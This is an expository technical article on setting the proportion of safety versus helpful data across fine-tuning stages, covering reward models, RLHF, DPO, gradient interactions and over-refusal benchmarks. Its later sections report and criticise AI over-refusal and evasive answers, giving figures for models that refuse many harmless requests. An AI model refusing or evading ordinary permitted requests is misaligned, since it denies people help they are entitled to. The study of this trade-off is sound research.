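# Choosing data mixture ratios to trade harmlessness against helpfulness

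## The two goals and the training stages where their balance is set

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first training, on a very large body of text, makes it fluent but does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates why more training is needed with a user who types "What is the capital of France?" and may get back more questions about capitals. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples and human judgements. Some of this material teaches the model to be useful, and some teaches it to avoid harm, for instance by declining to help with a crime. Every developer who fine-tunes a model chooses a proportion between the two, even if the share of safety material is zero.

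A model with too little safety training may help people who mean harm, and one with too much may refuse ordinary questions. Fine-tuning usually has several stages, so developers have to balance the two goals more than once, and in different ways.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and these are the usual terms. They describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and suggests a better approach when the request rests on a mistake. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory answers, politely refuses to aid a dangerous act, and takes care with sensitive advice. The trade-off discussed here is between helpfulness and harmlessness, since honesty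 raises problems of its own. Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user legitimately wants, and harmlessness is how well the model avoids answers that would cause or assist harm.

A model should decline a plainly harmful request, such as "How do I build a bomb?", and answer a plainly harmless one, such as "What is the capital of France?" A borderline prompt is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a running program, but its wording resembles a request for help with murder. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite that contrasts borderline prompts with unsafe ones, such as a prompt about killing a person. A model that has learned to refuse any request containing the word "kill" will handle the unsafe prompt correctly but wrongly refuse the Python question. Refusing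 a harmless request is called over-refusal. A related failure is the evasive answer, which avoids the request without helping or explaining why.

Borderline prompts differ from what Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call dual-use requests. A dual-use request looks legitimate, but a sufficiently detailed answer could help someone do damage, as with many questions in biology and computer security. The developer has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness for these requests, but not for the Python question, which is harmless when read correctly.

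How large the conflict looks depends partly on the definition of helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI count two kinds. Direct helpfulness is doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is serving the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example through a reasoned refusal that offers safe alternatives. If judges credit only the direct kind, every correct refusal of a bomb request counts as a loss of helpfulness, but if they credit both kinds, a good refusal can score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, likewise rejects the idea that helpfulness means naive instruction-following, and adds that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. The definition of harm is not fixed either. Askell and colleagues expected it to vary with people, cultures and circumstances,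 and left responsibility for it with whoever deploys the model.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the example answer, $y_i$ for its $i$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to text. Training lowers the loss

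$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

which is small when the model finds each token of the example answer likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum runs over the answer only. As Lambert explains, developers mask out the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions.

Safety data are training examples meant to teach harmlessness, such as a dangerous request followed by a polite refusal. The rest is helpful data. The proportion to choose is the safety share, the fraction of training examples that are safety data. This share can change a lot if it is measured in tokens instead of examples. If a mix holds 900 helpful answers of 300 tokens each and 100 refusals of 20 tokens each, the safety share is 10% in examples but less than 1% in tokens. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the refusals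 supply less than 1% of its terms.

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on one kind of example by a number called the loss weight. If all answers were equally long, a loss weight of 3 on a safety share of 10% would make the safety data count as much in the total loss as a 25% share would, but it would not add any new examples.

### Reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A reward model turns such comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, an assumption that goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model. With $y_w$ for the answer the person preferred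 and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all comparisons. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring answer.

At this stage someone has to choose how many comparisons concern helpfulness and how many concern harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who first measured the conflict between the two goals, collected the two kinds separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The first batch held 44,000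 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, a safety share of 49%. Two later batches consisted almost entirely of helpfulness comparisons, which lowered the overall share to 27%.

The balance also depends on the instructions given to the people who compare answers, which mixture ratios don't show. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models.

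### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

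Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from that starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to this average, which is multiplied by $\beta$ and subtracted from the reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that without the penalty, the model can drift away from such answers or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, and so to the balance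 SFT gave it.

The share of prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ that call for caution can differ from the share in the earlier stages. InstructGPT used three separate datasets, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Even a reward model that judges harm very well will have little direct effect on harmlessness if no prompts at this stage call for caution.

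A developer with one reward model for each goal also has to combine the two scores into one, commonly with a weighted sum, $w\,r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}$, as in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026). Yuan and colleagues instead multiply a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both of which run from 0 to 1. An evenly weighted sum gives 0.5 both to a curt refusal that is safe but useless ($h=0$, $s=1$) and to a dangerous answer that does all the user asked ($h=1$, $s=0$), while the product gives both 0. The product has no $w$ to set, but the developer still has to decide how steeply $s$ should fall for minor violations.

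### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, whose best solution for any reward $r$ has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the reward-model loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $g_\theta(x,y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives an answer and the probability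 that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

There is no visible KL penalty, but the reference model and $\beta$ carry it implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

In DPO, the preference pairs supply both the comparisons and the prompts, so the developer sets one safety share instead of two, and weights the loss on safety pairs instead of weighting rewards. The safety pairs' influence on training can differ somewhat from their share of the data, because the gradient of the DPO loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. A pair whose bracketed difference has reached 3 gets about a tenth of the weight of a pair at zero. If the safety pairs are easier to learn, their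 influence will fade first.

Current recipes often use these methods in sequence. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that involves many rounds of training at the leading laboratories and, in some recent recipes, ends by merging several specialist models into one. The data ratio in any single stage is therefore only one of several influences on the finished model.

### The Pareto front

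Suppose a developer trains four models on different data mixes and runs two tests on each. The harmful answer rate is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, and the prompts here are all harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better on both. The figures are invented.

| Model | Harmful answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
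|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 8% |
| C | 6% | 12% |
| D | 12% | 3% |

B gives fewer harmful answers than C and refuses fewer harmless requests, so nobody who cares only about these two rates has a reason to prefer C. A gives the fewest harmful answers of all and D refuses the fewest harmless requests, while B refuses fewer than A and gives fewer harmful answers than D. A, B and D form the Pareto front, the models for which no other model is at least as good on one goal and better on the other. C would be on the front if the developer had not trained B, so the front depends on which models have been built.

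Being on the front doesn't by itself make a model a good choice. A model that refused everything would be on the front, with 0% for helpfulness and 100% for harmlessness, but Röttger and colleagues rightly call such a model useless. Choosing between A, B and D requires judging how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal, and the developer of a homework tutor may judge this differently from the developer of a tool for security researchers.

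Moving along the front is easy to confuse with shifting it. Going from B to A is a move along the front, which lowers the harmful answer rate by 3 points but raises over-refusal by 12. If a new method produced a model E with a harmful answer rate of 4% and an over-refusal rate of 7%, E would beat B on both measures and replace it on the front, so the front would shift in this region. Going from C to B also improves both rates, but it only corrects a poor choice of mix and doesn't shift the front, because B was already available.

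If harmful answers fell from 5% to 2%, we therefore can't tell which kind of change occurred without knowing what happened to over-refusal. Even knowing both rates may not be enough. If a new method beats an old one when each is tested at a single setting, the old method may have been badly tuned, like C, and a different safety share might have closed the gap without worsening either rate. To show a shift, an experiment has to run the old method at several safety shares and find that none does as well.

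## How a data fraction or a loss weight moves the model

To test a method at several safety shares, a developer changes either how often safety data appears in training steps or how much weight it gets in the loss. A short calculation gives the effect of either change on an average step. The results also depend on what the developer holds constant while changing the ratio.

### The expected gradient

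The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter of the model, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{helpful}}$ be the average gradient over the helpful examples and $g_{\text{safety}}$ the average over the safety examples. Suppose a developer draws examples at random from a mix with safety share $p$ and gives the safety data a loss weight of $\lambda$. With probability $1-p$ the example is helpful and contributes $g_{\text{helpful}}$ on average. With probability $p$ it is a safety example and contributes $\lambda\, g_{\text{safety}}$. The expected gradient is therefore

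$$\mathbb{E}[g] = (1-p)\,g_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda p\,g_{\text{safety}}.$$

The share that would give the same balance without any loss weight is

$$q = \frac{\lambda p}{1-p+\lambda p}.$$

In a mix of 20,000 helpful and 1,000 safety examples, the safety share is 1,000/21,000, or 4.8%. A loss weight of 4 on the safety examples raises their effective share to 4,000/24,000, or 16.7%. Showing the model every safety example four times for each pass through the helpful data gives the same share, and the expected gradient has the same direction. The weighted gradient is 1.14 times as long because the weights no longer average to one, but a slightly lower learning rate corrects that.

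The formula fixes the proportions of the two gradients but not their lengths. An average gradient is long when the gradients of individual examples point the same way and short when they partly cancel. Refusals tend to be alike, so their gradients should cancel less. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, computed gradients for 200 harmful prompts with refusals and 200 harmless prompts with helpful answers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta. The ten main directions accounted for 78% of the squared size of the refusal gradients and 29% for the helpful answers. When they paired the harmless prompts with refusals instead, the latter figure rose to 57%, so the similarity of the answers accounts for part of the difference.

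Safety data can contribute more to an update than its share of the data if its gradients are more closely aligned with one another than those of helpful data. In a hypothetical case, each example's gradient has length 1, and the average cosine between two gradients is 0.5 for safety data and 0.05 for helpful data. The average gradients then have lengths of about 0.71 and 0.22, so a safety share of 4.8% supplies about 14% of the combined length.

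### Sampling more or weighting more

Sampling and weighting produce the same average step, but their individual steps differ. When a model sees a refusal for the second time, it has already learned part of it, so the gradient is usually smaller. A loss weight of 4 instead multiplies the first gradient by four, before the model has adjusted. With either method, the model may learn the wording of the same 1,000 refusals too closely.

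Resampling and reweighting also differ in gradient noise, and An, Ying and Zhu (2020) calculated the difference in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Suppose safety data makes up a share $p$ of the dataset, but the developer wants it to have the influence of a share $q$, and scales the weights so that both methods have the same expected gradient. With one example per step, the safety data contributes $q\,\|g_{\text{safety}}\|^2$ to the expected squared length of the gradient under resampling, and $(q^2/p)\,\|g_{\text{safety}}\|^2$ under reweighting. For $p=4.8\%$ and $q=16.7\%$, the contribution under reweighting is 3.5 times as large. In a one-dimensional simulation with a fixed learning rate, reweighted training started near the better of two solutions and jumped to the worse one, while resampled training stayed at the better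 one. However, their analysis gives every example in a group the same loss, so it leaves out any harm from repeating examples.

Training in batches reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With batches of 32 examples and a safety share of 4.8%, about 21% of batches contain no safety examples, and a loss weight on safety data has no effect in those batches. If the developer samples safety data at 16.7% instead, only 0.3% of batches contain none.

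Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW add another difference between reweighting and resampling. AdamW divides the gradient for each parameter by the square root of a running average of its past squares, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant, such as the factor of 1.14 above, has almost no effect. But the average of squares is larger when the gradient is noisier. If each step used one example, the resampled run's steps would be about 1.9 times as large as the reweighted run's for a parameter that only safety examples affect. Larger batches narrow this gap too.

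These differences are unlikely to matter much for a modest loss weight such as 2. At 10 or more, a loss weight and the matching data fraction may produce different models.

### Counting by example or by token

So far every example has counted equally, which is true only if the training code averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. If it averages over all tokens instead, long answers count for more. If the 1,000 refusals have 40 tokens each and the 20,000 helpful answers have 400 each, the refusals supply 40,000 of 8,040,000 tokens, or 0.5%. A loss weight of 4 raises this to 2%, compared with 16.7% when every answer counts equally. Reaching 16.7% would take a weight of 40.

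The gap between safety data's share of examples and its share of tokens can also be large in real mixes. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 safety examples, and in another run added 10,000 general examples. Safety data made up half the examples in the second mix but only about 16% of the input tokens (3.97 million of 25.21 million).

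Batch settings can change how the loss is averaged without the developer noticing. Some training code averages over the tokens in each small batch that fits in memory, then averages the results. This is averaging by example when each small batch holds one example, and close to averaging by token when it holds many. Someone who copies a published ratio without this detail could get an effective ratio that is off by a factor of ten.

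A token share isn't an exact measure of influence either. Once a refusal has begun with "I'm sorry, but", the model can predict much of the rest, and tokens it predicts well yield small gradients.

### Three ways to vary a ratio

A developer can compare a 4.8% safety share with a 50% share in three ways, and the resulting mixes have little in common except the ratio.

| Mix | Helpful examples | Safety examples | Total |
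|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix, 4.8% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 50%, total held fixed | 10,500 | 10,500 | 21,000 |
| 50%, helpful data held fixed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 50%, safety data held fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When the total number of examples is fixed, adding 9,500 safety examples means removing 9,500 helpful ones. If helpfulness falls, the cause may be the added safety data, the missing helpful data, or both. Holding the helpful data fixed, as Meta did in its mixing experiments for Llama 2, removes the second cause, so the same safety data can appear to reduce helpfulness much less. This comparison is right for a developer who already has the helpful data and can train for longer. For a developer limited to 21,000 examples, it leaves out the effect of losing a helpful example for every safety example added.

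How much a fixed set of safety examples improves safety depends on how much general data is mixed in with it. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples and raised the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. With more general data, the model lost less general ability but also gained less safety.

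The effect of a data ratio also depends on the model and on which weights are trained. Mou and colleagues compared safety data alone with a mix of 4,000 safety and 12,000 general examples. Training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on safety data alone cut the harmful answer rate on one set of adversarial prompts from 40% to almost zero, but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 71.2 to 60.4. Adding the general data raised the mathematics score only to 61.4, and the harmful answer rate rose to 16%. They then trained on safety data alone with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. This gave a mathematics score of 70.2 and a harmful answer rate of 8%, both better than with the mix. Much of the drop in this model's mathematics score therefore came from changing all the weights. General data helped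 more on Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 54% to 9% after full training on safety data alone, but was 63% with the mix.

### The founding experiment

Bai and colleagues ran the first systematic scan of the ratio in 2022, using reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They kept the training set at 42,000 comparisons and raised the safety share from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They measured how often each reward model matched human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness on held-out comparisons.

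Reward models trained on only one goal did far worse than chance on the other. The fixed amount of training data can't explain this, because a reward model that simply lacked data on harm should score close to 50% on harm comparisons. To score well below that, it must have learned a rule that gives the wrong answer, such as always preferring the more compliant reply. Between the extremes, large models did well on both goals across a wide range of data shares, while small ones had a more distinct peak. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to classify the request first and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models separate the two kinds of request more successfully.

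A second scan used all the data and varied the loss weight on the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10. If these comparisons make up 30% of the data, a weight of 10 has the same effect as raising their share to 81%. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion.

These results describe reward models, not the behaviour of trained assistants. Accuracy depends only on which of two given answers scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scores. A reward model could rank nearly every test pair correctly and still produce an assistant that refuses the question about killing a Python process. The flat curves for large models are therefore weak evidence that the ratio matters little for a finished assistant.

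Chen and colleagues ran a smaller scan that does measure behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary requests and 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. They then lowered the loss weight on the harmful prompts from 1 to 0.5, which reduced those prompts' effective share of the mix from 40% to 25%. Average over-refusal across five tests fell only from 14.5% to 12.5%, while the harmful answer rate on 516 harmful prompts rose from 2% to 12%. The result may not carry over to larger training runs, because the dataset was small and already included borderline prompts, but it shows that lowering the loss weight on harmful prompts can increase harmful answers much more than it reduces over-refusal.

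### Whether the two kinds of data conflict

The expected gradient also shows what a conflict would look like. To a first approximation, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on helpful data by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} \approx -\eta\big[(1-p)\,\|g_{\text{helpful}}\|^2 + \lambda p\; g_{\text{helpful}}\!\cdot g_{\text{safety}}\big].$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the last term is zero and safety data affects helpfulness only by displacing helpfulness data in the mix. If they point partly the same way, safety data also helps with helpfulness. If they point partly in opposite directions, safety data undoes some of the progress on helpfulness. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. For gradients of equal length and a negative $c$, the helpful loss rises only when $q$ exceeds $1/(1-c)$, which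 is 86% for $c=-0.16$. A mild conflict in a mixed run therefore slows the learning of helpfulness but seldom reverses it, whereas in a stage that uses only safety data, any negative $c$ raises the helpful loss.

Measured cosines vary, partly because researchers define the two gradients differently. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients of a user's task data and safety data when the task data is clean, so by this measure ordinary helpful data doesn't conflict with safety data. The cosine falls to −0.05 when a quarter of the task data is harmful and to −0.16 when all of it is.

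*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports contrary evidence. When Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the direction that improved usefulness had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that made the model less safe, across many layers and stages of training. The paper derives the safety direction by comparing gradients on paired safe and harmful data, which may detect a conflict that the gradient of refusals alone does not.

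Counts of how often gradients have opposing signs are harder to interpret. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that task and safety gradients had a negative product in a large fraction of training steps, but two unrelated gradients, measured with noise, would also have one about half the time. In *MAPES* (2026), four gradients, each for a different value, differed in sign on about 71% of the parameters measured. Four random signs would differ on 87.5%, and the average cosine between the gradients was +0.51. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares the total change in the weights after training for each goal, and also finds moderate positive cosines and only a mild trade-off.

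Two goals can interfere with each other even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B on one goal at a time, using comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. They measured the share of test pairs on which training strengthened the model's preference for the better answer, so 50% means no overall change. The share for helpfulness was 38.1% after training on harmlessness alone, and the share for harmlessness was 41.1% after training on helpfulness alone. This reproduces Bai's earlier result in a newer model with a different method. When they trained on the second goal, the model lost part of what it had learned from the first, even though the gradients of the two goals were nearly at right angles.

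The choice of dataset mattered more. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, training on helpfulness alone raised the harmlessness figure to 73.5%, and training on harmlessness alone left helpfulness at 51.4%. The conflict that Bai and colleagues found therefore comes partly from their data, in which the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from almost entirely different prompts.

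An average over the whole model can also hide a conflict in one part of it. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head, a small unit that selects which earlier tokens to use. A head scored high if its safety and utility gradients opposed each other and general ability depended on it. They then fine-tuned only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads, or only the highest-scoring quarter, on the same 10,000 examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, training the low-scoring heads gave an average of 73 on general tests and 82 on safety tests, against 55 and 77 for the high-scoring heads. In Mistral 7B, training the low-scoring heads again preserved more general ability, but the model was less safe. The same data mix can thus affect safety and general ability quite differently depending on which parameters are trained.

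The gradients offer a more direct explanation of over-refusal on borderline prompts. Chen and colleagues derived a condition under which a small training step on harmful prompts makes the model favour refusing a borderline prompt over answering it. Across three models, the condition held for 70% to 84% of the borderline prompts they tested. The predicted changes correlated only moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), so this mechanism is probably one cause among several. Still, it explains why more safety data can increase over-refusal even when every example in the mix has the correct answer.

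The training method may also matter. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that several reasoning tasks interfered strongly with one another in SFT but little in reinforcement learning, where the updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal. They did not study safety data, so it is only a plausible guess that reinforcement learning would tolerate a wider range of proportions of safety data.

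### Whether larger models tolerate a wider range

Later evidence on model size is thinner than the evidence on gradients, and it doesn't clearly extend what Bai and colleagues saw in reward models. Sun and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same 10,000 safety examples, then tested how well each followed instructions. With SFT, the score fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. The 3-billion model's score fell least, but that model also improved least at refusing harmful requests. With DPO, the drop shrank with size, from 6.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1. Every run used safety data alone, so the experiment measures the drop at one extreme of the mixture but not the width of the safe range between the extremes.

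Chen and colleagues' condition for over-refusal was also no less common in the larger model they tested. It held for 70% to 74% of borderline prompts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and for 80% to 84% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A developer working with a much larger model has some reason to hope that the exact ratio will matter less, but would still need to test several ratios on the finished assistant.

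## Measuring harmful answers, needless refusals and evasive answers

A developer comparing data mixes needs at least four measurements of each trained model: the harmful answer rate on prompts that deserve a refusal, the refusal rate on ordinary requests, the refusal rate on borderline prompts, and a graded score for the helpfulness of safe answers. The graded score is needed because a one-line refusal and a careful explanation can both be safe.

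Ordinary requests need their own test even though models seldom refuse them, because they are far more common than borderline ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals, which is why researchers concentrate on borderline prompts. But suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are borderline, and a model refuses 30% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then refuses three borderline requests and about five ordinary ones, and a test made only of borderline prompts would miss the five ordinary refusals.

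Graders should score every model's helpfulness on the same prompts, including those it refuses. If they score only the prompts a model answered, refusing difficult ones can raise its average.

### Four tests of over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe prompts of XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some types use words with a second, violent meaning, while others are requests for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. Because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, they also edited the safe prompts into 200 unsafe ones. Every prompt is a one-sentence English question, so the test leaves out long documents and conversations. They stress that the test can reveal a weakness but cannot prove a general strength. The overall refusal rate can also depend on one unusual type of prompt. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals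 in 2023, 13 were on questions about fictional characters, such as one about James Bond's social security number.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts, because language models wrote it. Mixtral, an open model, produced 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. Measured against expert labels, the vote accepted 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote, which Cui and colleagues consider an upper limit, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic.

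The share of toxic prompts is probably higher in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting for refusals also selects for toxic prompts that the vote mislabelled as safe. If the selection kept 90% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the safe ones, the toxic share would rise from 1.8% to 14%. A model that refuses a few per cent of this subset may therefore be correctly refusing toxic prompts.

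CoCoNot (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) covers reasons for not complying besides danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites its categories of "incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests, for which the best response may be a question or an admission of uncertainty. Counting refusals handles such responses badly, since they are neither refusals nor what the user asked for. CoCoNot also has harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, but leading models now answer nearly all of them.

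The test set of *FalseReject*, which also supplies training data, is the hardest of the four for current models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write harmless prompts that looked harmful and another criticise them over several rounds. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a pool refused it. Human annotators then picked about 1,100 prompts that seemed sensitive but had a safe answer, given enough context. Without that context, many of the prompts are ambiguous and a cautious partial answer is often reasonable. The refusal rate on this set is a poor measure of how often a model refuses everyday requests.

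### Partial and evasive answers

A count of refusals treats an evasive answer as a success if it contains no refusal. Even careful manual labelling can miss evasive answers. On XSTest, Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses stricter rules. Annotators read the whole response and judge whether it delivers the requested content in a form that serves the user's purpose. They label it partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part of that content and non-compliance if it delivers none, even when the tone is friendly.

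Zhang and colleagues sort answers in a way that also takes safety into account. A direct refusal declines the request. Safe partial compliance recognises the risk and avoids harmful content but still engages constructively. Full compliance does what the user asked. Write $R$, $P$ and $F$ for the numbers of these answers and $N$ for the number of prompts. The Useful Safety Rate is then

$$\text{USR}_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{R+P}{N}, \qquad \text{USR}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{F+P}{N}.$$

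On the FalseReject test, Llama 3.1 405B fully complied with 56.3% of prompts. Its Useful Safety Rate, which also counts safe partial answers, was 74.6%, so about 18% of its answers were safe but partial and 25% were direct refusals. Counting partial answers as refusals would have put its refusal rate at 44%. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 88% of prompts and had a Useful Safety Rate of 99.7%, so it almost never refused outright.

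This score's weakness is that it gives full credit for partial compliance on both kinds of prompt. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every prompt, even simple factual questions, would score 100% on both. Developers should therefore also report how often the model fully complies with harmless prompts.

Weidener and colleagues studied the same problem in biology. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ in the target protein. The first version targets a harmless human protein and the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The third, which they call dual-use, targets a toxin or a protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026, and three model graders placed every answer on a five-step scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no response. They measured how well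 a model tells the requests apart with Youden's $J$, the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. $J$ is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often.

| Model | Refused, all requests | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | $J$ | Full answers, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 3.0% |
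| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 16.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 0.08 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 16.2% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by $J$. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many more harmless requests than Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Ranking the models by refusal rate alone would make that change look like an improvement in safety.

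The last column shows the partial answers that a count of refusals misses. Grok refused 82% of the dual-use requests and Gemini only 17%, yet each fully answered 16.2%. Gemini partly answered another 64%. MiniMax refused about as often as Gemini but fully answered four times as many dual-use requests. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partly answered at least a tenth of them.

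It is not clear how many of those partial answers were safe. The scale measures how complete an answer is, and an answer that leaves out a lot can still contain the dangerous step. Graders found a safety-related reason in only 32% of the partial answers from those nine models, so many of the others may have been incomplete for reasons unrelated to caution.

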